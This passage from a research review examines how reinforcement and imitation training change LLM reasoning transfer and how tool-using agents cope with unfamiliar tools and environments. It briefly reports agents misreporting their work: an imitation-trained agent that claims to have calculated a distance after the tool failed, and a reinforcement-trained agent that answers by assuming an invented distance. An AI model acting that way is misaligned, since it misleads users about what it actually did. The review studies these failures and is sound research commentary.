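| After reinforcement | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions. "Other tasks" include following instructions and answering questions about a passage. The paper gives 60.0% for other reasoning after reinforcement training, but its four scores in that category average 51.0%.

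About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same untrained model on ACPBench and measured 54.3%. The two teams probably prompted the model or scored its answers differently. If so, much of the apparent transfer to planning may come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

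Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement preserves other skills because it changes the model less. On mathematics problems, reinforcement shifted the model's average internal state by 8.5 units, compared with 19.2 for imitation. But on the other tasks the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, while the scores differed by 32 points. The size of the shift doesn't explain why imitation did so much more damage there. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines component skills such as calculating, listing cases and checking for errors. Reinforcement kept these skills more balanced, while imitation strengthened a few and often pushed others below their original level.

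Imitation can make a model very narrow. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to refute false mathematical statements. Before training, it recognised 27% of true theorems as true. Training it to imitate counterexamples reduced this to zero, because it then offered a counterexample to every statement. Reinforcement raised the figure to 65%, even though every statement in the training set was still false.

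The reward mattered too. Recognition of true theorems reached only 34% when the program also gave partial credit for counterexamples that met only some of the conditions. Calling every statement true would earn a perfect score on this test, but that can't fully explain the trained model's results, because the model also found valid counterexamples to half of the false statements in a separate test.

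### Pass@N and the dispute over new abilities

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on a later attempt. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and there are $m$ problems, then on average

$$\text{Pass@}N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Training can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024. For example, a model might solve five of ten problems with a probability of 30% per attempt and the other five with a probability of 1%. Its Pass@1 is 15.5%, and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%, because a model with a 1% chance per attempt nearly always succeeds at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first five probabilities to 60% and four of the others to 5%, but lowers the last to zero, Pass@1 rises to 32% and Pass@1024 falls to 90%.

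Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained models did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

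The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models never solved. On two competition problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions probabilities well within the range of its own. The researchers conclude that reinforcement makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new kinds of reasoning. Imitating a stronger model did extend what a model could solve, since a model trained that way outperformed its base model however many attempts both had.

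Lucky guesses can inflate these results. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

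*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports the view that reinforcement mostly brings out existing abilities. The researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement and solved afterward. When they sampled 64 solutions per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. However, its success rate on these problems was 23.5% with a single sample, so they were not very hard for it to begin with. Short training mostly taught the model how to format its solutions, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

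Other evidence suggests that reinforcement training can produce new abilities. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged reinforcement widened the range of problems a model could solve, mainly where the base model had solved few. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that limited answers to 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, the ordinary way of applying the rules tended to exceed this limit. The base model produced almost no complete solutions even in 1,024 attempts, while the reinforcement-trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

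In the same experiment, a model trained to imitate its own successful solutions improved faster at first but then stopped improving. Reinforcement worked more slowly and kept helping until training ended. This is direct evidence that reinforcement can make it practical to get solutions that the base model almost never produces, though no finite number of samples could prove that the base model gave them zero probability.

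### The same problems, opposite results

Cheng and colleagues tested how much these results depend on the model and the task. They used reinforcement learning to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. Each model trained for 200 steps and generated 16 solutions to each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million solutions in total.

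Outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions on 8 of 14 tests:

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Calling a tool correctly (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
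| Understanding time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Two of the eight reversals include changes of less than one point, so they may be noise. The larger ones still show that mathematics training does not consistently help or harm performance in a given subject. Some losses have little to do with reasoning. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so its response counted as wrong.

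Imitation again did more damage than reinforcement, lowering Qwen's score on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma's on all 14. Yet on AIME 2024 it raised Qwen's score to 63.0%, while reinforcement reached only 33.1%. The imitated solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why they suited Qwen better than Gemma. On a test of scientific knowledge, both models trained by imitation scored zero. It is more likely that their answers were in the wrong form or ran past the length limit than that they had lost all their knowledge.

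The effect on Pass@1024 also varied:

| Model and test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The AIME changes are too small to support either side. Each competition has 30 problems, and Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from just two of them. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved one three times and the other once. Random guessing would give about one correct answer per problem over that many attempts, so the base model may not have known how to solve either problem.

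BoxNet, a test of planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, gives stronger evidence. On one problem, the original Gemma model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model succeeded in 749. Cheng and colleagues also compared two plans, one from each model. The original model delivered one of three boxes, while the trained model delivered all three, including one that had to make an intermediate stop. But training made Gemma less reliable on the BoxNet problems it could already solve, so its Pass@1 fell.

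Training can also remove a good method that the model used often. A version of Qwen trained on both mathematics and programming failed to solve a contest problem that the original model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The original model could solve it efficiently by sorting the numbers first, but every program the trained model wrote was too slow.

### Fewer strategies per problem

To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after mathematics training. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 responses from each version and had another language model group them by main idea. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, the original responses used three methods, while all 16 responses after training used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value.

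In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Such a strategy isn't necessarily new to the model, since one that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. A second set of responses from the original model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so part of the 12.7% must be due to limited sampling.

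Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a language model first selects a strategy from a fixed library and then uses it to produce an answer. Their theorem says that training on a problem favours every strategy that works for it, and that these preferences carry over to a new problem according to its similarity to the training problems. In the limit, only the strategies with the most support from training survive on the new problem. They keep the relative probabilities they had before training:

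$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{valid}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured and valid})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured})}$$

Suppose a model tries strategies A, B and C on a new problem with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only C works. If training reinforces B and C equally and eliminates A, the probability of choosing C doubles to 40%. If training reinforces A and B and eliminates C, the model can no longer solve the problem. The same process can therefore cause transfer or forgetting.

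The proof makes strong assumptions. It represents each problem by a fixed list of numbers and assumes that the lists for different training problems are independent. It assumes that the model can learn to separate right from wrong answers on all its training problems, that training proceeds in tiny steps, and that the penalty for departing from the original model is almost zero. To turn strategy choices into test scores, Cheng and colleagues also assume that learning to carry out a strategy on the training problems doesn't help the model carry it out on the new problem.

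Real training probably violates several of these assumptions. More importantly, the theorem can't show whether reinforcement creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed library of them. It does show that coverage can widen without new strategies, since raising a rare strategy's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 100 can make a problem solvable within 1,024 attempts.

### Some subjects gain from any training

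In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the training subject and kept the model the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the gain in percentage points:

| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
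|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics scores improved whichever subject it trained on. Its logic and puzzle scores improved much more when it trained on the same kind of problem than when it trained on any other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics but few logic problems or puzzles of these kinds. If so, training on any checkable task could bring out the mathematical skill it already had, but it had little existing skill in logic or puzzles to bring out.

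The science gains may not reflect greater knowledge of science. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored around 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it. It had probably learned to give its answer in a usable form more often.

The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, and the science score was close to guessing. Training in one subject can therefore help another if it comes first but harm it if it comes later. These results come from one small model, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

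### Chess in words

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* examines reinforcement learning in chess using Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct. The model was too weak at chess for reinforcement learning to work well on its own, so the researchers first trained it to imitate moves and evaluations from a chess engine. They then applied reinforcement learning to tasks such as finding a good move and listing a piece's legal moves.

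Some versions learned to name the best move immediately, and others to write out the best line of four to six half-moves with an evaluation. After reinforcement training, both kinds performed about equally well. The versions trained on whole lines mostly chose moves that fitted their written reasoning, while those trained on single moves often reasoned towards one move and played another. The single-move versions' moves still improved, and writing more did not explain the improvement.

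We can't assume that the reasoning these versions write out is the search that produced the move. The researchers suggest that such a model may have already selected a move internally, much as a policy network does, and that its text partly rationalises that move. They used another language model to judge whether the text fitted the move but did not test whether altering the text would change the move, so the cause of the move remains uncertain.

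Showing the model how to search didn't help either. One set of training texts described a tree search in words, with candidate moves, replies, evaluations and rejected branches. A model trained only on these texts performed worse than one trained on ordinary sampled answers. A smaller model trained on them could predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, because much of the text consisted of stock phrases. This compares with 29% for texts with only best moves and 24% for texts with only best lines. The model may therefore have learned the wording of a search more easily than how to judge a position, which a search also requires.

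The best version did better than a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on several of the chess tests. It still played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3, possibly because its training positions came mostly from the middle and end of games.

### Strategies, combinations and knowledge

The evidence is strongest for the transfer of strategies that a model already has. Models improve at mathematics after training on puzzles, but they can often solve the same problems before training if they have enough attempts, and after training they use fewer strategies per question. This transfer can be very useful, because a method that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who needs one answer. It also does harm when training suppresses a method that another task requires.

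The evidence that reinforcement teaches new combinations is more limited. Gemma's complete plans in BoxNet and the short solutions in the controlled experiment both went from practically absent to common. A model may produce each part of a solution without putting the parts together, and rewarding complete solutions could teach it to combine them. But neither result establishes that the model learned a general way of combining skills. Establishing that would require testing it on combinations of known skills withheld from training, as in the SCAN experiments.

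New knowledge transfers least between domains. A reward indicates whether an answer was right, but not why, and it can't supply a fact that the model never produces. The chess model needed an engine's moves before reinforcement was useful, and practice on mathematics did little to improve performance on knights and knaves puzzles. If someone changed how a chess piece moves, better reasoning could help a model work out the consequences, but the model would first have to read the new rule or discover it by acting. Models that can run programs and observe the results have a way to make such discoveries during the task.

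## Tool-using agents in tools and environments they were not trained on

A tool-using agent can discover a changed rule by trying an action and observing what happens. The agent consists of a language model and the program that carries out the model's actions. It reads the current state, usually reasons in text, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it gives an answer or runs out of turns.

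### Each call as an experiment

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tools around a database of places in Beijing. In one task, a user gives a phone number and asks where the place is. None of the tools turns a phone number into a location, so the agent first looks up the name that belongs to the number, then passes the name to another tool, which returns the coordinates. At step $t$, the agent chooses its action from the history so far:

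$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the request, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the result of an action. The model's weights don't change during the task, so whatever the agent finds out has to be in this history.

Each tool call partly tests a hypothesis. One task in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, is to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. The agent can wire the substance to a battery and a light bulb and see whether the bulb lights up. The simulator computes the outcome, so the agent doesn't have to predict it. AlphaZero's search program similarly computed the result of each simulated chess move by applying the true rules. The environment therefore does part of what a search program would do, and it follows the current rules even after they change.

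The agent still has to think of something worth trying and interpret the result correctly. It also can't always undo an action, whereas a search program can undo a simulated move.

### Acting with and without written-out reasoning

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. The agents used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each had 150 steps of reinforcement learning in one of four text-based environments: SciWorld, ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (a simulated online shop), and Sokoban (a 6 × 6 grid with one box).

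The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting points for the main training. The "WebShop start" had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The "imitation start" had learned from expert runs in SciWorld and from a model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. Some test environments were therefore left out of the main training but had already been used to prepare the starting model.

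The researchers also trained agents that had to act without writing any reasoning first. Each pair in the table gives the success rate in per cent with reasoning and then without it. Bold marks the environment the agent trained in, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Nothing further | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
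| WebShop | ALFWorld | **73.0 / 77.0** | 15.2 / 0.8 | 14.0 / 7.5 | – |
| WebShop | WebShop | 10.8 / 8.2 | **58.0 / 62.0** | 12.8 / 17.8 | – |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 20.5 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 17.2 | **48.5 / 35.5** | – |
| Imitation | Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Imitation | ALFWorld | **82.5 / 73.2** | 30.5 / 1.0 | 9.8 / 6.5 | 10.0 / – |
| Imitation | WebShop | 17.0 / 4.5 | **67.0 / 52.8** | 9.0 / 12.5 | 13.8 / 11.0 |
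| Imitation | Sokoban | 20.0 / 9.2 | 34.0 / 25.8 | **49.8 / 74.8** | 13.0 / 7.8 |
| Imitation | SciWorld | 19.8 / 6.2 | 35.8 / 32.5 | 12.0 / 14.0 | **38.2 / 35.5** |

Training in one environment rarely helped in another. Even with reasoning, the agents ended below their starting level in 16 of 18 cases, so "better transfer" here mostly means a smaller drop in performance.

Of the agents trained in ALFWorld from the WebShop start, the one without reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld (77.0% success against 73.0%) but much worse in WebShop (0.8% against 15.2%). Across the 17 comparisons in environments other than the one the agents had just trained in, average success was 17.8% with reasoning and 11.7% without, and reasoning helped in 13 of them. The advantage of skipping reasoning in ALFWorld is less consistent, since the agent without reasoning did worse there from the imitation start.

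Liu and colleagues conclude that agents without reasoning learn shortcuts that suit only their training environment. This is plausible, but the evidence that agents need to compare plans is weak. About two fifths of the average performance loss comes from the two agents trained on ALFWorld that nearly always failed in WebShop. ALFWorld actions are phrases such as "go to drawer 5", while WebShop requires clicks and searches in a fixed form. Writing a few sentences about the shop may be enough to stop an agent from using the wrong kind of action.

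Removing reasoning did not consistently hurt agents in Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents trained elsewhere did slightly better without it in three of five comparisons. For agents trained in Sokoban, whether reasoning helped or hurt depended on their starting point, and the best of them, which scored 74.8%, did not reason in text. If reasoning helped mainly by letting agents compare plans, removing it should have done the most damage in Sokoban.

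In a published sample of Sokoban reasoning, the agent doesn't compare plans either. The box is directly above the player, but the agent describes it as in front of the player and then chooses to move right, into a wall.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the agents without reasoning lacked it in both training and testing. Their losses could come from brittle habits learned in training, or from having no chance to think when they met something unfamiliar. Testing every agent both with and without reasoning would separate these explanations.

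### Longer descriptions and longer tasks

Liu and colleagues then looked for properties of the training environments that predicted how well agents kept their skills elsewhere. They measured how much information an agent has to read by the average number of characters in a state. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. To compare the agents, they ranked them in each unfamiliar environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. These are the totals for the imitation start:

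| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Agents trained in the two environments with both long descriptions and long tasks did best in environments they were not trained on. Realism seemed to matter less. The agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, had a success rate of 13.0% in SciWorld, compared with 10.0% for the agent trained in ALFWorld, which resembles SciWorld much more. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, as its success rate in SciWorld fell to 9.7%. Four environments are also too few to establish which properties matter, and the researchers call this evidence indicative.

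They tested the effect of longer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training runs, without changing the tasks. ALFWorld gained objects such as a greasy bowl, WebShop gained advertisements, and Sokoban gained rubble beyond the walls. Average success in environments the agents were not trained on rose from 16.4% to 19.2%, with improvements in 11 of 15 cases. Success in the training environment changed by at most four percentage points.

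This suggests that agents transfer better when training forces them to pick out the relevant information. It doesn't show that natural environments with long descriptions help for the same reason, because the added details, such as a greasy bowl, are irrelevant to the agent's task.

Practice before reinforcement learning also protected some skills at the expense of others. After training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 56.4% with the WebShop start but by 11.2% with the imitation start, which had included many more kinds of run. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which was missing from the imitation data. After training in WebShop, success in Sokoban rose by 2.4% with the WebShop start and fell by 36.2% with the imitation start.

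### Changing the tools after training

Lv and colleagues kept the environment small and changed one thing at a time. Their 12 tools look up places by name, coordinates or phone number, or calculate distances and ticket prices. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that an agent couldn't answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, and tested both agents on 880 tasks with different places.

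The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training, with the change in percentage points in brackets. Where the researchers altered several tools separately, the figures are averages.

| What changed | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| The request has vaguer or more roundabout wording | 78.3 (−4.0) | 74.8 (−16.6) |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75.2 (−7.0) | 61.0 (−30.3) |
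| The label for a tool's inputs has a new name | 81.6 (−0.7) | 92.4 (+1.0) |
| A tool's name becomes a synonym | 78.5 (−3.8) | 90.3 (−1.1) |
| A tool's name gains a small extra word or number | 76.7 (−5.5) | 90.6 (−0.8) |
| A tool's name becomes a random code | 65.2 (−17.1) | 86.0 (−5.3) |
| A familiar name now belongs to a different tool | 49.8 (−32.5) | 68.7 (−22.7) |
| Results arrive in a looser format | 82.2 (−0.1) | 90.5 (−0.9) |
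| A tool returns nothing, but another would work | 55.2 (−27.0) | 62.5 (−28.9) |
| A tool returns an error, but another would work | 55.3 (−27.0) | 67.7 (−23.6) |
| The error message names the tool to use instead | 57.3 (−24.9) | 89.1 (−2.2) |
| The error message gives a corrected input | 57.6 (−24.7) | 83.7 (−7.6) |
| Ticket discounts change | 72.7 (−9.6) | 92.4 (+1.1) |
| A new tool replaces two separate calls | 81.0 (−1.3) | 90.2 (−1.2) |
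| The order in which tools depend on each other reverses | 39.7 (−42.6) | 43.6 (−47.7) |
| The whole task moves to medical registration | 59.2 (−23.1) | 87.8 (−3.5) |

The agent trained by reinforcement usually handled changed tools better than the agent trained by imitation. It read the tools' descriptions instead of relying on their names, and it applied new discounts correctly. The agent trained by imitation sometimes noticed a new rule but didn't follow it. In one case it quoted the new discount factor of 0.1 but gave the original price as 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, a factor from its training, gives 94.

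The agent trained by reinforcement handled changed requests worse than the agent trained by imitation. Irrelevant text lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the imitation agent. The reinforcement agent had trained on requests without irrelevant text, so it may never have needed to ignore any. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that adding distractions to training requests helps.

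The last two rows of the table give the most evidence about planning. In the medical version, every tool had a new name and description, but each corresponded to a tool from training, and the tools fitted together in the same way. The reinforcement-trained agent kept nearly all of its accuracy, so it had learned a structure that didn't depend on the original words.

Reversing the dependencies changed that structure. In training, an agent could get coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. After the reversal, a name gives a phone number, so getting coordinates from a name takes two calls instead of one. The tool descriptions contain everything needed to find the new route, and a simple search program would find it almost immediately because 12 tools allow only 144 sequences of two calls. Yet both agents lost about half of their accuracy. In the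 transcripts, they often assume that the old connections still exist.

So these agents could follow a familiar sequence of steps with unfamiliar tools but often failed to plan a new one. Training had still helped, since the original model solved only 20.2% of the reversed tasks. But at three earlier stages of imitation training, accuracy on those tasks had dropped below that, to between 13% and 17%.

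### When a test fails

The reinforcement-trained agent switched tools much more readily when an error message named a replacement. On a scale where 1 means immediate switching, it scored 0.99 with such a message and 0.37 when the message named no alternative, even though a working one was in its list. The agent could follow a correction but was much worse at generating its own next attempt, which is the part of search that the environment leaves to the agent.

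Sometimes no tool worked, and the right response was to say so. The imitation-trained agent refused to answer in 0.2% of these cases, compared with 12.2% for the original model. In one transcript, it claimed to have calculated a distance after the distance tool failed. The reinforcement-trained agent often acknowledged the failure but still answered, once by assuming a distance of 10,000 metres. Every training problem had a solution, so reinforcement never rewarded it for refusing.

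These failures also occur outside simulation. Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with a live route-planning service, retrained both agents and found the same overall patterns.

### Practising with disturbances

The researchers also tried to fix the imitation-trained agent by altering 30% of its training examples. In some, tools had new names and descriptions. In others, calls returned unexpected messages followed by a correction, or ended in a fatal error followed by a refusal.

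The remedy worked well on the tests the researchers chose. When a different tool was given a familiar name, the agent had lost 50.4% of its original accuracy in the hardest version of the test. With the remedy, it lost 4.1%. Its refusal rate on impossible tasks rose to 99.6%. It also did well on solvable tasks, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

The paper reports that the remedy reduced the loss caused by reversed dependencies from 28.0% to 9.8%. But the figures before the remedy match the detailed results for the medical test at every stage of training and don't match those for reversed dependencies. The figures are probably mislabeled, so it is unclear whether the remedy helps an agent plan a new route.

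When the agent trained with one disturbance at a time, the benefits were specific to that disturbance. Varying only the names and descriptions of tools reduced the loss from misleading names to 14.9%, but the agent still refused only 2.1% of impossible tasks. Practice with fatal errors raised refusals to 99.2% but left large losses elsewhere. More varied tools in training therefore made the agent rely less on names, but didn't give it a general ability to handle surprises. Similarly, training KataGo against one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others.

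### Learning to write the tool

An agent can also handle a new task by writing a tool for it. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement learning method they call SMITH to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to do this.

In half of the training tasks, the model builds a tool. It gets four questions with answers, then writes a Python function and a short description of its inputs. A copy of the model uses the tool on 16 hidden questions, which are harder than the examples, so a function that only fits the examples earns little reward. In the other half, the model has to answer a question by calling a tool with access only to its description, not its code, so a vague description also lowers the reward.

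Training covered 13 kinds of problem, including converting numbers between bases, the Tower of Hanoi, and knights and knaves. The held-out test used 10 other kinds, such as calendar arithmetic, syllogisms and combining four numbers to make 24.

| Method | Trained kinds | Held-out kinds | Tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 4B model, reasoning in text | 58.0% | 55.7% | 3,206 |
| Same 4B model, writing tools without training | 77.6% | 58.3% | 174 |
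| 30B model, writing tools without training | 74.0% | 74.1% | 405 |
| 4B model with a library of tools (CRAFT) | 74.1% | 76.5% | 418 |
| 4B model imitating a 32B model's use of code (ReTool) | 92.2% | 63.2% | 633 |
| SMITH | 85.2% | 79.9% | 100 |

SMITH did best on the held-out kinds of problems, though its lead over CRAFT is small. ReTool did better on the kinds used in training, but its score fell 29 points on the held-out ones. Training the model on tool building and tool use together also seems to help. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 78.3% on the held-out kinds, while a version trained only to build tools scored 68.8%.

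The tools SMITH had written also helped other models. A model with 350 million parameters solved 11.6% of the held-out problems on its own and 42.9% with SMITH's tools. A 30B model scored 74.5% with SMITH's tools and 71.9% with its own. The small model had no part in SMITH's training, so its gain is good evidence that the tools contain methods that work beyond the examples. The 30B result is weaker evidence because a 30B model also helped judge the tools during training.

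Some of the skill also carried over to tools written by other people. On a standard test of calling unfamiliar functions, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 48.6%. When Tam and colleagues trained an 8B model the same way, its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 55.8%.

This is useful transfer, but it is not evidence that the network can succeed without search. A short Python function can try every way of combining four numbers, and the network then needs only a few tokens to call it. The network recognises what kind of procedure the examples require and writes it correctly, but if that procedure is a search, the search runs in the program.

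### ARC-AGI-3 and the program around the model

The agents in these experiments were mostly small, so we can't infer from their failures what the largest current models can do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests frontier models in interactive environments that are new to them, all of which humans can solve. Frontier models scored close to zero when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. The April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

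Scores then rose quickly. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for that model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the program that runs the agent's loop: it passes each state to the model, carries out the chosen action and controls what the model sees of its earlier steps. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and the foundation treats its score as the one to compare between models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the record of earlier steps.

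In an unfamiliar environment, an agent's record of what has happened so far matters a great deal, because its weights don't change as it acts. If the agent discovers after ten moves that a certain object opens a door, and that discovery later drops out of the text the model receives, the agent has to make it again. A better way of keeping the record could therefore raise the score considerably without containing any solutions.

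Crediting the model with 62.7 points and the OpenAI features with the other 37.2 would be wrong, because the Standard harness is also a program and the model can't play without a harness. The features might do little for a weaker model that can't work out the rules. Running several models with both harnesses would show how much the gain depends on the model.

OpenAI says Astra saturates the benchmark, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Both can be right, because the nearly perfect score is for one model with one harness on one set of environments. The 62.7% score is already strong evidence that a current model in a general-purpose loop can cope with many unfamiliar environments. Neither score shows whether it does so by comparing plans, trying things out, or recognising similarities to what it has learned.
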